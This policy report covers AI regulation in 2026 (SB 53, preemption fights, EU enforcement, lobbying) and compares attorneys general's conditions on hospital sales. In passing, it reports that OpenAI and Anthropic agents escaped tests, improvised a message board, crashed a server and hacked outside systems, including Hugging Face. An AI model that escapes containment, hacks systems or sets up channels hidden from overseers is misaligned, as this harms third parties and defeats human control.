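The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability "high," and its framework required safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with that rating. The Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place.

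OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had no definitive test of whether a model could work independently, so it relied on indirect tests.

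The dispute shows a weakness in making companies' own policies binding. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it when releasing the model, and chose the tests that decided whether it applied. A regulator's rule can also be ambiguous, but the company doesn't supply the official interpretation. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed.

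The July break-in at Hugging Face fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The title page of the California Department of Justice's complaint over the break-in doesn't cite SB 53.

New York's law might not have covered the break-in either. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, but the OpenAI agents stole data without injuring anyone.

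### The federal campaign against state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have discouraged states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a group to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered too burdensome, threatened some of the broadband grants for states with such laws, and asked for a bill that would preempt state rules.

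Trump's executive order could not preempt state AI laws by itself. The administration needs an act of Congress, a regulation that Congress has authorized, or a court ruling to do that. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed the order.

Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems became the main test case. The state legislature had already postponed the law from February to June 2026. On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued to block it on constitutional grounds (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). The Justice Department joined the suit later that month. In May, before any court had ruled on the constitutional claims, the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one due to start in January 2027. The lawsuit and the approaching start date had given lawmakers reasons to hurry.

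xAI had also sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they use to train models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes two main arguments. One is that the law takes the company's trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. The other is that it forces the company to speak, in violation of the First. The case is on appeal, and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, has joined a brief defending the law.

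AB 2013 is a modest law, but if xAI wins its free speech challenge, the ruling could do more lasting damage to state AI laws than federal preemption would. SB 53 and RAISE also depend on requiring companies to publish information, so the same reasoning could be used against them. A later Congress can repeal a statute that preempts state laws, but neither Congress nor a state legislature can override a constitutional ruling by passing a new law.

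In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. The draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about dangerous AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

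Preemption of this kind could give the public better monitoring for those three years, because neither SB 53 nor RAISE requires outside audits, so it would not be simple deregulation. The danger is that a single Congress could then weaken or underfund the only rules in force, and states could not fill the gap until the freeze ended.

There was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, which should make it harder to pass a bill that only removes state protections. A trade like the June draft remains possible, but Trump would have to sign it or Congress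 override his veto.

### Delay and enforcement in Europe

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Most of its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job or loan applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed postponing both sets of rules, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. European lawmakers moved the first set to December 2027 and the second to August 2028.

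Missing standards are a fair reason to delay rules, since a company cannot easily meet a requirement that nobody has spelled out. But a delay gives opponents more time to seek further cuts to the rules before anyone has benefited from them.

The EU did not postpone its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, such as those made by OpenAI and Anthropic. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for one violation.

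The Commission may soon use these powers. On December 4, Reuters (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) explains that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU has a gap much like California's, because both laws focus on released models and these models did their damage before release.

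### Stricter oversight after the break-ins

The FTC, which released Rytr, began investigating much larger AI companies in 2026. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *Scoop*, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Sends Civil Investigative Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic Over AI Safety* (2026), citing Curi's source, adds that each demand was more than 50 pages long, covered marketing and privacy as well as security, and would be followed by orders for executives to testify.

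The investigation is more consistent with the Rytr decision than it seems. When it released Rytr, the FTC said it would keep pursuing companies that deceived consumers about their AI, and its demands for marketing material fit that approach. Still, the demands suggest that the government wanted to do more than protect AI companies.

The probe also covers METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). This could help the public if the FTC obtains evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's reviews. It could also make other evaluators warier of seeing confidential material, since a subpoena might follow.

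OpenAI also changed its position on SB 53. It had opposed the bill before it passed, but on August 21, 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law. OpenAI said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for serious incidents while models are still being trained or tested, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. In the same statement, OpenAI said that without a federal law it favored "reverse federalism," in which states adopt compatible rules that can become the basis for a national standard.

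OpenAI has practical reasons to want this, though they don't make the proposal bad for the public. It had to improve its monitoring after the break-in anyway, and a legal duty would impose similar costs on its competitors. Compatible state laws would also save it from having to meet several different sets of requirements. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes a similar change of approach in OpenAI's negotiations over a California law on chatbots.

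OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is too narrow. It covers conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It might not have covered the agents' improvised message board or the crash of an OpenAI server, both of which preceded the attack on Hugging Face. A better definition would also include escapes and sabotage inside the developer's own systems, where a warning could still prevent harm to others.

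California has gone further than OpenAI asked. On September 9 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for organizations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. OpenAI supported both bills and the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Later that month Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

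The resulting recommendations appeared on November 18. They include state-written safety standards, mandatory independent testing, and power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Together these would come close to creating a standing authority over AI companies, but they are only proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

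### Legal form, timing and public alarm

| Rule | Legal form | In effect when challenged? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty for large models | Executive order | Yes | Trump revoked it after 15 months |
| Ban on Rytr's review service | Consent order | Yes | The FTC ended it after a year |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | No | Lawmakers cut the fines and dropped a ban |
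| Colorado's AI law | State statute | No | Lawmakers delayed it, then replaced it |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | EU statute | No | Lawmakers delayed most of them by 16 months, and those for regulated products by 12 |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | Yes | In force, with proposals to strengthen it |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | EU statute | Yes | In force, and enforcement began on schedule |

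The rules' legal form best explains which ones lasted, because it determined who could remove them. Trump could end the executive order alone, and his appointees could end the Rytr order. He could not repeal SB 53, so he had to seek help from the courts and Congress, which he had not obtained after a year.

But the comparison only shows how statutes hold up against opposition from outside the state government. Democrats governed California throughout, and nobody yet knows whether SB 53 would survive a legislature that wanted to repeal it. Colorado's Democrats narrowed their own law while still in power. A statute seems to protect AI rules well from a hostile president, but much less from the legislature that passed it.

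Timing explains which statutes in the table lawmakers weakened. They cut or postponed the three that had not yet taken effect and kept the terms of the two that had. Before a law takes effect, companies have spent little on complying and few people benefit from it. Afterward, companies have published frameworks and hired staff, the kind of investment that Patashnik found helps reforms last. But five statutes are too few to confirm this explanation, and the two that kept their terms are still new. Being in effect also did not protect the Biden and Rytr orders, which officials later ended.

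Public alarm is a weaker explanation for why rules survived. SB 53 had lasted almost seven months when OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and the Senate had rejected preemption a year earlier. Alarm better explains the investigations, audit laws and proposals that followed, but it did not bring back the federal reporting duty. The FTC's investigation depends on the commissioners' continued interest, as the Rytr order did.

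Alarm about AI has a lasting effect only if lawmakers turn it into duties that start soon. California has until January 2029 to set up its auditor registry, and the state will not bar unregistered auditors until then. Newsom ordered agencies to move faster, but his successor can withdraw that order. The industry also has more than two years to seek changes before the ban begins.

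## Interview and press studies of AI industry influence

Lawmakers weakened several AI rules after companies lobbied against them, but the timing alone does not prove that the lobbying caused the changes. Two academic studies looked for industry influence more directly, one by interviewing policy experts and the other by counting signs of influence in news articles.

### What policy experts saw in early 2024

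Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only when it leads to an outcome against the public interest, but the public interest was hard to define. When they asked what AI regulation should achieve, their interviewees named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

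They also asked which channels of influence mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, often privately |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund research or promote academics who already agree with them |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold information or release only what helps them |
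| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' expertise or prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for content or host events with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies reward or threaten politicians with money |

One interviewee thought that companies were setting the agenda through their own safety policies and the 2023 White House commitments. Later events fit that view. California's SB 53 relies on published safety frameworks, a format Anthropic introduced two years earlier, while New York dropped its proposed ban on risky releases. But legislators may also have copied the format because it was a practical starting point.

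These counts show how often a channel came up, not how much it changed policy. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. Leaving out the developers avoided self-serving testimony but excluded the people who knew best what companies had asked for.

Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured US AI policy, though many worried about its influence. No government they discussed was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so they could say little about how companies escape existing duties. Some expected more movement between government and industry once rules existed, because companies would want to hire the officials who wrote them.

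### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drafted a list of ways companies gain influence, based on earlier research and more than ten months of weekly meetings in which seven experts discussed news about AI regulation. They tested the list on 25 articles, revised it, and applied it to 75 more. The final version has 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on research and public debate.

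Two team members read each of the 100 articles separately and then agreed on its labels. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common category was influence on research and public debate, followed by evasion of the law. The team marked companies as disregarding existing laws in 17% of articles and misinterpreting them in 14%. About half the articles contained an argument that the team saw as justifying capture. The most common was "regulation stifles innovation", in 16% of articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%.

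How the team chose the articles strongly affects these percentages. The first 25 came from the researchers' own collection of articles about regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, or 12% overall. If the team had used 75 articles from its own collection and 25 from Reuters, the overall figure would have been about 31% at the same rates.

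The Reuters sample was also unrepresentative of AI policy as a whole. The team kept only stories whose headlines contained certain words, including "antitrust," "regulation" and the names of large technology companies, then picked the relevant ones by hand. It found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75 stories, but that 85% is not the share of policy decisions that companies influenced. Reporters also favor unusual events, so they cover lawsuits while most routine lobbying goes unreported.

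The labels required a lot of judgment. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Some disagreement is natural with 27 mechanisms to choose from, and the readers dropped labels they could not agree on. Still, another team could easily arrive at a total other than 249.

The study also counts conduct that would not be capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. For example, it includes companies breaking copyright law, which does not necessarily involve influencing an official. It also includes governments repeating industry arguments, although officials may have reached the same views independently. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether any mechanism affected a regulatory outcome. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes well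 beyond that evidence. The study is more useful as a list of things to investigate than as a measure of how common capture is.

### Whether safety rules favor large companies

R Street, a free-market think tank, worries about capture in the opposite direction, where large AI companies may support safety rules because the rules hurt smaller competitors. It borrows the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists," named for the illegal liquor sellers and religious campaigners who both gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. In AI, the Baptists are sincere safety advocates, who give a respectable public reason for rules that large companies want for profit.

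The mechanism is plausible because many compliance costs don't grow with a company's size. A $2 million annual audit equals 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year but 4% for one that earns $50 million. R Street adds that large developers have a motive to seek such protection, since competition has cut the quality-adjusted price of generative AI by about 80% since 2023.

But R Street does not identify an AI rule that a large company obtained in this way, and the main state laws fit its account poorly. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. OpenAI also opposed SB 53 before it passed, which suggests the company did not expect the law to protect it. OpenAI's later request for stricter rules fits R Street's account better, because by then the company had to improve its own monitoring anyway.

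Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviews touched on competition. One interviewee said that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture, such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A self-interested accusation can still be correct. R Street's argument would be stronger against a licensing system or an audit requirement that also covered small developers.

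R Street prefers private governance, such as insurers and voluntary standards bodies that compete for customers' trust. It expects a lax provider to lose its credibility and then its business. However, a developer that chooses and pays its own certifier may prefer a lenient one. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as a model, but those agencies, paid by the issuers, gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees warned that companies can capture auditors and standards bodies too.

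### Separating influence from agreement

Together, these two accounts can explain almost any result. A weak rule can be attributed to companies blocking a stronger one, and a strict rule to large companies wanting to burden their rivals. Neither explanation is convincing without evidence of what would have happened if companies had not tried to influence the rule.

Suppose companies lobby 100 governments to drop an AI rule and 70 do so. If 60 would have dropped it anyway, the lobbying changed only 10 decisions, although all 70 look like capture from outside. Lobbyists often concentrate on officials who are already sympathetic, which makes it even easier to overestimate their influence.

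The best evidence would show an official changing position after contact with a company, with no other event explaining the change. Researchers could compare drafts from before and after a meeting, check whether new wording came from the company, and look at what the official had said earlier. For example, a company memo proposing the cuts Governor Kathy Hochul made to the RAISE Act, followed by a change in her position, would be evidence of influence, while records showing that she planned the cuts before the industry contacted her would be evidence against it.

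Comparing officials can help where records are missing. If similar officials face the same decision but companies heavily lobby only some of them, a difference in their decisions is some evidence of influence, provided the companies did not choose the easier targets. Close elections offer a cleaner test, because districts where industry-funded candidates barely win are probably much like districts where they barely lose. Researchers could compare how the winners in the two groups of districts vote in office.

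To support R Street's account, researchers would need to show that a large company sought a costly requirement, that officials chose it over a version that spared small firms, and that fewer competitors then entered the market.

These tests will miss some influence. Agenda-setting, the channel that came up most often in the interviews, can keep an idea from reaching a draft, so there may be no change of position to find.

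### Lobbying and campaign money in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, which draws on federal disclosures. Their total since the start of 2024 was about $37 million, roughly half of it from 2026.

Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, put Meta's spending for the same three months at $5.9 million. OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million in the first half of the year, together slightly less than Meta's three-month total, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Federal filings omit lobbying in state capitals, where legislators wrote SB 53 and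 the RAISE Act.

Campaign spending was larger. Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million of AI money on races for 68 House and Senate seats. AI developers and wealthy individuals donated even more, over $180 million, to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

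This money came from two opposing camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. An advocate was therefore wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

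The camps' biggest fight was a June primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a coauthor of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an obvious ally.

In November, the AI industry lost the competitive race on which it had spent the most. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that two super PACs spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. Voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that day. Before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly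 not working.

Counting wins and losses can overstate or understate a super PAC's influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how a cryptocurrency super PAC network could report a success rate of about 92% by backing many candidates already likely to win. It won 10 of 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

The losses are weak evidence about the effect of AI money specifically, because Democrats did well nationally and most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost. In Florida, for example, Public First spent about $857,000 on a losing Republican, while Leading the Future backed the winning Democrat. Gioino (2026) reports in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that big donors outside the AI industry also did badly.

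The results contradict the simplest account of political spending, in which money wins elections and the winners deliver the policy. They don't rule out subtler effects. Money for a safe candidate may buy a meeting later. The attack on Bores may also have discouraged other legislators from sponsoring AI bills, even though the candidate who beat him had also campaigned on AI safety. Researchers could test for this deterrent effect by checking whether legislators with difficult primaries sponsored fewer AI bills after June.

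Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's donations to President Trump's incoming administration had already clearly led to favorable policy. But Trump had his own reasons to favor fewer AI rules, and his FTC later opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic. Favorable policy after a donation could reflect the donors' influence, or they could have given to a president who already agreed with them.

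The congressional results also do not show how money affects the state offices that hold agreements like OpenAI's. Fewer voters follow a race for attorney general, so the same sum may have more effect there. An attorney general could make later influence easier to detect by keeping a public log of meetings with the company and publishing any proposed change to its agreement before signing it.

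## Hospital sales with conditions set by attorneys general

The attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI relied on a power that their offices have long used in hospital sales. Many American hospitals began as charities. When a for-profit company wants to buy one, the state's attorney general can often demand promises to the public in return for not opposing the sale.

Promises made by hospital buyers are easier to check than those made by AI companies, but they may be harder to keep, since charities often sell for lack of money and the buyer takes on the same financial problems. The charity also usually gives up control of the hospital, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit kept some control of the company.

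### What Massachusetts obtained from Steward

By 2010 Caritas Christi, a Catholic charity with six hospitals in eastern Massachusetts, had large debts, aging buildings and underfunded pensions for about 13,000 current and former employees. After a search of nearly four years, it agreed to sell to Steward Health Care, a new company owned by the private equity firm Cerberus. Steward would pay about $495 million, mostly by taking over pensions and debts.

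The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010) sets out the terms on which Martha Coakley, who then held the office, agreed to the sale:

- Steward would keep all six hospitals open for three years. For two more years it could close one only after two consecutive years of losses, an 18-month review and six months' notice.
- For three years it would not sell the system or borrow money to pay its owners.
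- It would spend $400 million on the system within four years and give any shortfall to a charity that Coakley chose.
- It would pay $1.5 million at closing for five years of monitoring by her office and the state health department.

Coakley obtained the right to enforce the main promises herself, because Caritas might have no money or staff to do so after the sale. She could ask a judge for specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. But the terms specified no payment for closing a hospital early, although Steward would owe $25 million to charity if it ended the hospitals' Catholic affiliation. That amount was meant to be large enough to deter Steward from ending the affiliation casually, but not so large that it would endanger the hospital system.

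Some members of the public asked for longer terms, including ten years without closures and seven without a sale. Coakley refused, saying that no other bidder had accepted even a three-year ban on selling and that a longer promise to keep hospitals open would make Steward cut back its other commitments. She also said that supporting one or two failing hospitals indefinitely could endanger the rest.

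### What Steward broke and what it waited out

Steward kept most of its promises to Caritas while they were in force, and most of the harm came later. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Reports on Steward Health Care System* (2015), Steward spent or committed $423 million on the hospitals, and all six were still open after five years.

| Event | Date | Did a condition forbid it? |
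|---|---|---|
| Steward closes Quincy Medical Center | December 2014 | Yes, but Coakley waived it |
| Steward sells its hospital property and pays Cerberus $484 million | 2016 | The ban on selling the Caritas hospitals had expired in 2013 |
| Cerberus leaves, and the new owners pay themselves $111 million | 2020 | No, for the same reason |
| Steward files for bankruptcy | May 2024 | No |
| Carney Hospital, one of the original six, closes | August 2024 | Its protection had expired in 2015 |

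In a separate purchase in Quincy, Steward promised in 2011 to keep a hospital there for ten years. It could have ended that commitment early because of sustained losses, but not until around October 2018. Steward announced the closure in November 2014 and shut the hospital within two months, although state law requires 90 days' notice. In January 2015 Coakley waived the promise in exchange for temporary services, including an emergency room until the end of 2016.

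The settlement did not penalize Steward for closing the hospital, according to The Boston Globe's *MA attorney general requires Steward to maintain Quincy emergency room* (2015), but Steward faced fines of up to $30,000 a month if the emergency room shut early. Quincy had lost an average of $1.7 million a month in 2013, so even if the same fine had applied to closing the whole hospital, closing would have been far cheaper than staying open. Coakley had reasons to settle. Quincy had few patients, and the health department judged a quick closure safer for them. A judge might also have hesitated to order a company to keep running a nearly empty hospital. A fixed payment for early closure would have given the city some money without such an order.

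Nine months after the monitoring ended, Steward sold its hospitals' land and buildings to Medical Properties Trust and began paying rent on them. Medical Properties Trust (2016) valued the deal at $1.25 billion, including $50 million for a small stake in Steward. *The Long, Twisting Tale of Steward Health Care* (Agarwal and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Cerberus received a $484 million dividend, about twice the $246 million it had invested.

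In 2010 members of the public warned that assets might be sold to reward investors, which is what happened in 2016. A five-year ban on sales would have expired ten months before the 2016 property sale, while a seven-year ban would have prevented it only if the ban covered property as well as the company itself. Brookings' *Lessons from the collapse of Steward Health Care* explains that the state could not review the deal under general law because it was a real estate transaction.

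OCCRP's *How Private Equity and an Ambitious Landlord Put Steward Health Care on Life Support*, an investigation based on nearly 300,000 leaked documents, concludes that the 2016 deal made Steward's collapse inevitable because the company could not afford the rents. But by the end of 2014, Steward's liabilities already exceeded its assets by $185 million. The sale probably made a failing company worse, and banning it might only have delayed the collapse.

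### A monitor that saw the problem

The attorney general's office published those figures. Yet its final report, issued in December 2015 under Coakley's successor, Maura Healey, opened with the statement that "the most dire of these concerns have not come to pass." Nancy Kane, a Harvard professor who analyzed Steward's finances for the report, told Brookings that the office had "really downplayed how dire the situation was" and removed some of her team's criticism over their objections. Healey said the report had been very clear about Steward's financial problems.

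Both accounts fit the text, which has a reassuring introduction but details the losses. Kane did not say Steward had asked for gentler wording, so her account is not evidence of capture. It does suggest that a consultant should be free to publish findings separately from the office that approved the deal.

Healey also said she had no basis for extending the monitoring, because Steward had met the agreement's terms. The agreement was set to end on a fixed date, regardless of the company's condition. Steward lost money every year through 2014, so if the agreement had required monitoring until the company made a profit two years in a row, officials would still have been monitoring the company when it sold its property in 2016.

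A permanent state agency, the Center for Health Information and Analysis, did no better. It had demanded Steward's audited accounts for years and fined the company more than $300,000 in total, but the agency's first director said the fines were too small to motivate Steward. Another permanent agency, the Health Policy Commission, could publish reports on hospital deals but could not block them or set conditions, according to GBH's *Lawmakers zero in on private equity in health care amid Steward troubles* (2024).

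When Steward filed for bankruptcy, it owed $6.6 billion in long-term rent. Healey, by then governor, said she had no authority to stop Carney and a second hospital, Nashoba Valley, from closing. Massachusetts later agreed to pay $66 million for the property of a third, St. Elizabeth's, to keep it open under a new operator. Within a year of the filing, five Steward hospitals nationwide had closed for good and many others had gone to new investors with few conditions, according to a report cited by Healthcare Dive.

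A January 2025 state law bars new licenses for hospitals whose main campus is owned by a real estate investment trust, such as Steward's landlord, but allows existing leases to continue. It also raises the penalty for withholding financial data from $1,000 to $25,000 per violation.

### Mission Health's longer promises

North Carolina's legislature removed one set of conditions before the state's attorney general negotiated another. In 1995 the state let Mission Hospital in Asheville merge with its local competitor in return for state oversight of its finances. The legislature ended the oversight in 2015 but left Mission's monopoly in place. Hall (2025), in *Lessons Learned from HCA's Purchase of Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina*, found no convincing reason for the repeal and concluded that it paved the way for Mission's $1.5 billion sale in 2019 to HCA, the largest for-profit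 hospital chain.

Josh Stein, then attorney general, had only limited power to review the sale, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Sues HCA* (2023). He still persuaded HCA to promise to maintain listed services for ten years instead of five, according to the department's *Key terms before and after Attorney General’s Office negotiations*. HCA also agreed to build two new facilities.

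The sale proceeds funded a new foundation, Dogwood Health Trust, which is responsible for enforcing the agreement and hires the monitor, according to Mountain Xpress' *HCA hands itself a clean bill of health for Mission sale agreement*. This solved one problem Coakley had faced, because the seller left behind an organization with the money to enforce the promises.

| | Steward in Massachusetts | HCA in North Carolina |
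|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Keep six hospitals open for three years, and two more with exceptions | Maintain listed services for ten years, until 2029 |
| Who watched | Attorney general and health department, for five years | An independent monitor, plus HCA's own yearly reports |
| Who paid or hired the watcher | Steward paid $1.5 million in advance | Dogwood hires the monitor |
| Remedy | Specific performance and other legal remedies | Specific performance only, according to Dogwood's lawyer |
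| Result | Mostly kept until it expired | Disputed, and awaiting trial |

For the first few years the monitor reported that HCA was complying, and HCA has cited those reports in its defense, according to The Source on Healthcare Price & Competition's *North Carolina Attorney General Files Suit Against HCA*. Stein sued anyway in December 2023, in Dogwood's name, alleging that HCA had let emergency and cancer care decline. That month government inspectors found emergency patients in "immediate jeopardy," the most serious federal finding against a hospital.

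The following April, Dogwood hired a new monitor, Affiliated Monitors, which has reported "potential non-compliance" three years in a row. The verdict may have changed because the second firm was stricter or because the evidence had become too strong to overlook. The findings did not force Dogwood to act, because the new monitor has relied on the lawsuit to settle how the agreement will be enforced.

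The lawsuit has moved slowly, partly because of the agreement's wording. McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA* reports that in July 2026 Judge Julianna Theall Earp sent most of the claims to trial. She wrote that by 2023 Mission appeared to have had trouble always meeting the standards for its trauma center level. But HCA had promised only services "generally consistent" with those standards, and she could not tell from the contract what that meant. She dismissed a claim about round-the-clock ear, nose and throat surgery for lack of evidence.

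In October, HCA began disputing the state's authority to enforce the agreement at all, according to North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state's authority* (2026). State senator Julie Mayfield called this "grasping at straws."

Delay helps HCA even if it loses the suit. Dogwood's lawyer, quoted in Carolina Public Press' *Mission Hospital plan of correction*, said that specific performance is the only remedy under the agreement. The suit has already taken three of the promise's ten years, and only a little over two remain. If a trial and appeal take two more, a judge could order HCA to keep a promise that is about to expire. A clause that paused the ten-year term during litigation would remove this advantage.

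The suit survived a change of attorney general. Stein became governor in January 2025, and his successor, Jeff Jackson, said he would continue it, Jones reported in *New Attorney General Says He Will Keep Fighting HCA in Court*. Both men are Democrats, so the case does not show whether a suit like this would survive a change of party.

### Charity care on paper

Hall's study gives an unusually clear example of a sale condition eroding. HCA had to maintain a charity care policy about as generous as Mission's or those of other large nonprofit hospitals. Mission's board compared the two companies' policies and chose HCA's, which looked somewhat more generous.

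In practice, HCA applied the policy only to treatment too urgent to postpone. It usually asked eligible patients for a large deposit before treatment and approved the free care only afterward. The share of Mission's services that HCA reported as charitable fell substantially. Someone comparing the written policies could have found HCA compliant, even though poor patients might not have received operations that could wait.

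HCA also cut patient-care staffing from above the average of 11 similar hospitals to the bottom of their range, and Mission's yearly profit rose to over $100 million, several times its earlier level. The sale agreement protected a list of services, but a hospital can keep offering a service with far fewer nurses. Hall based his account partly on 50 interviews, which some people declined to give, but the staffing and profit figures come from standard financial reports. Patients' ratings of their experience fell sharply, but Mission's overall quality ratings did not.

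HCA did better on construction, completing several large projects, though Hall thinks most of them would probably have happened without a sale. Steward also met its spending target. Both cases fit the prediction that companies keep one-time promises more reliably than promises that require ongoing spending.

Pressure from outside the agreement seems to have worked faster than the agreement did. Hall saw signs of improvement after federal officials threatened to exclude Mission from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, although Stein's suit was also pending then. The effect may not have lasted, since by June 2026 Mission had received four "immediate jeopardy" warnings in five years (Livingston 2026, *The murky future of Mission*). Exclusion is also too drastic to use often, because it could close the hospital, and federal officials have no power to impose smaller fines for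 poor care. A separate antitrust suit also brought a concrete gain, a settlement that extended the sale agreement by three years for the hospital in Brevard, a nearby town, as Carolina Public Press reported.

### Escrow in Rhode Island and bankruptcy in California

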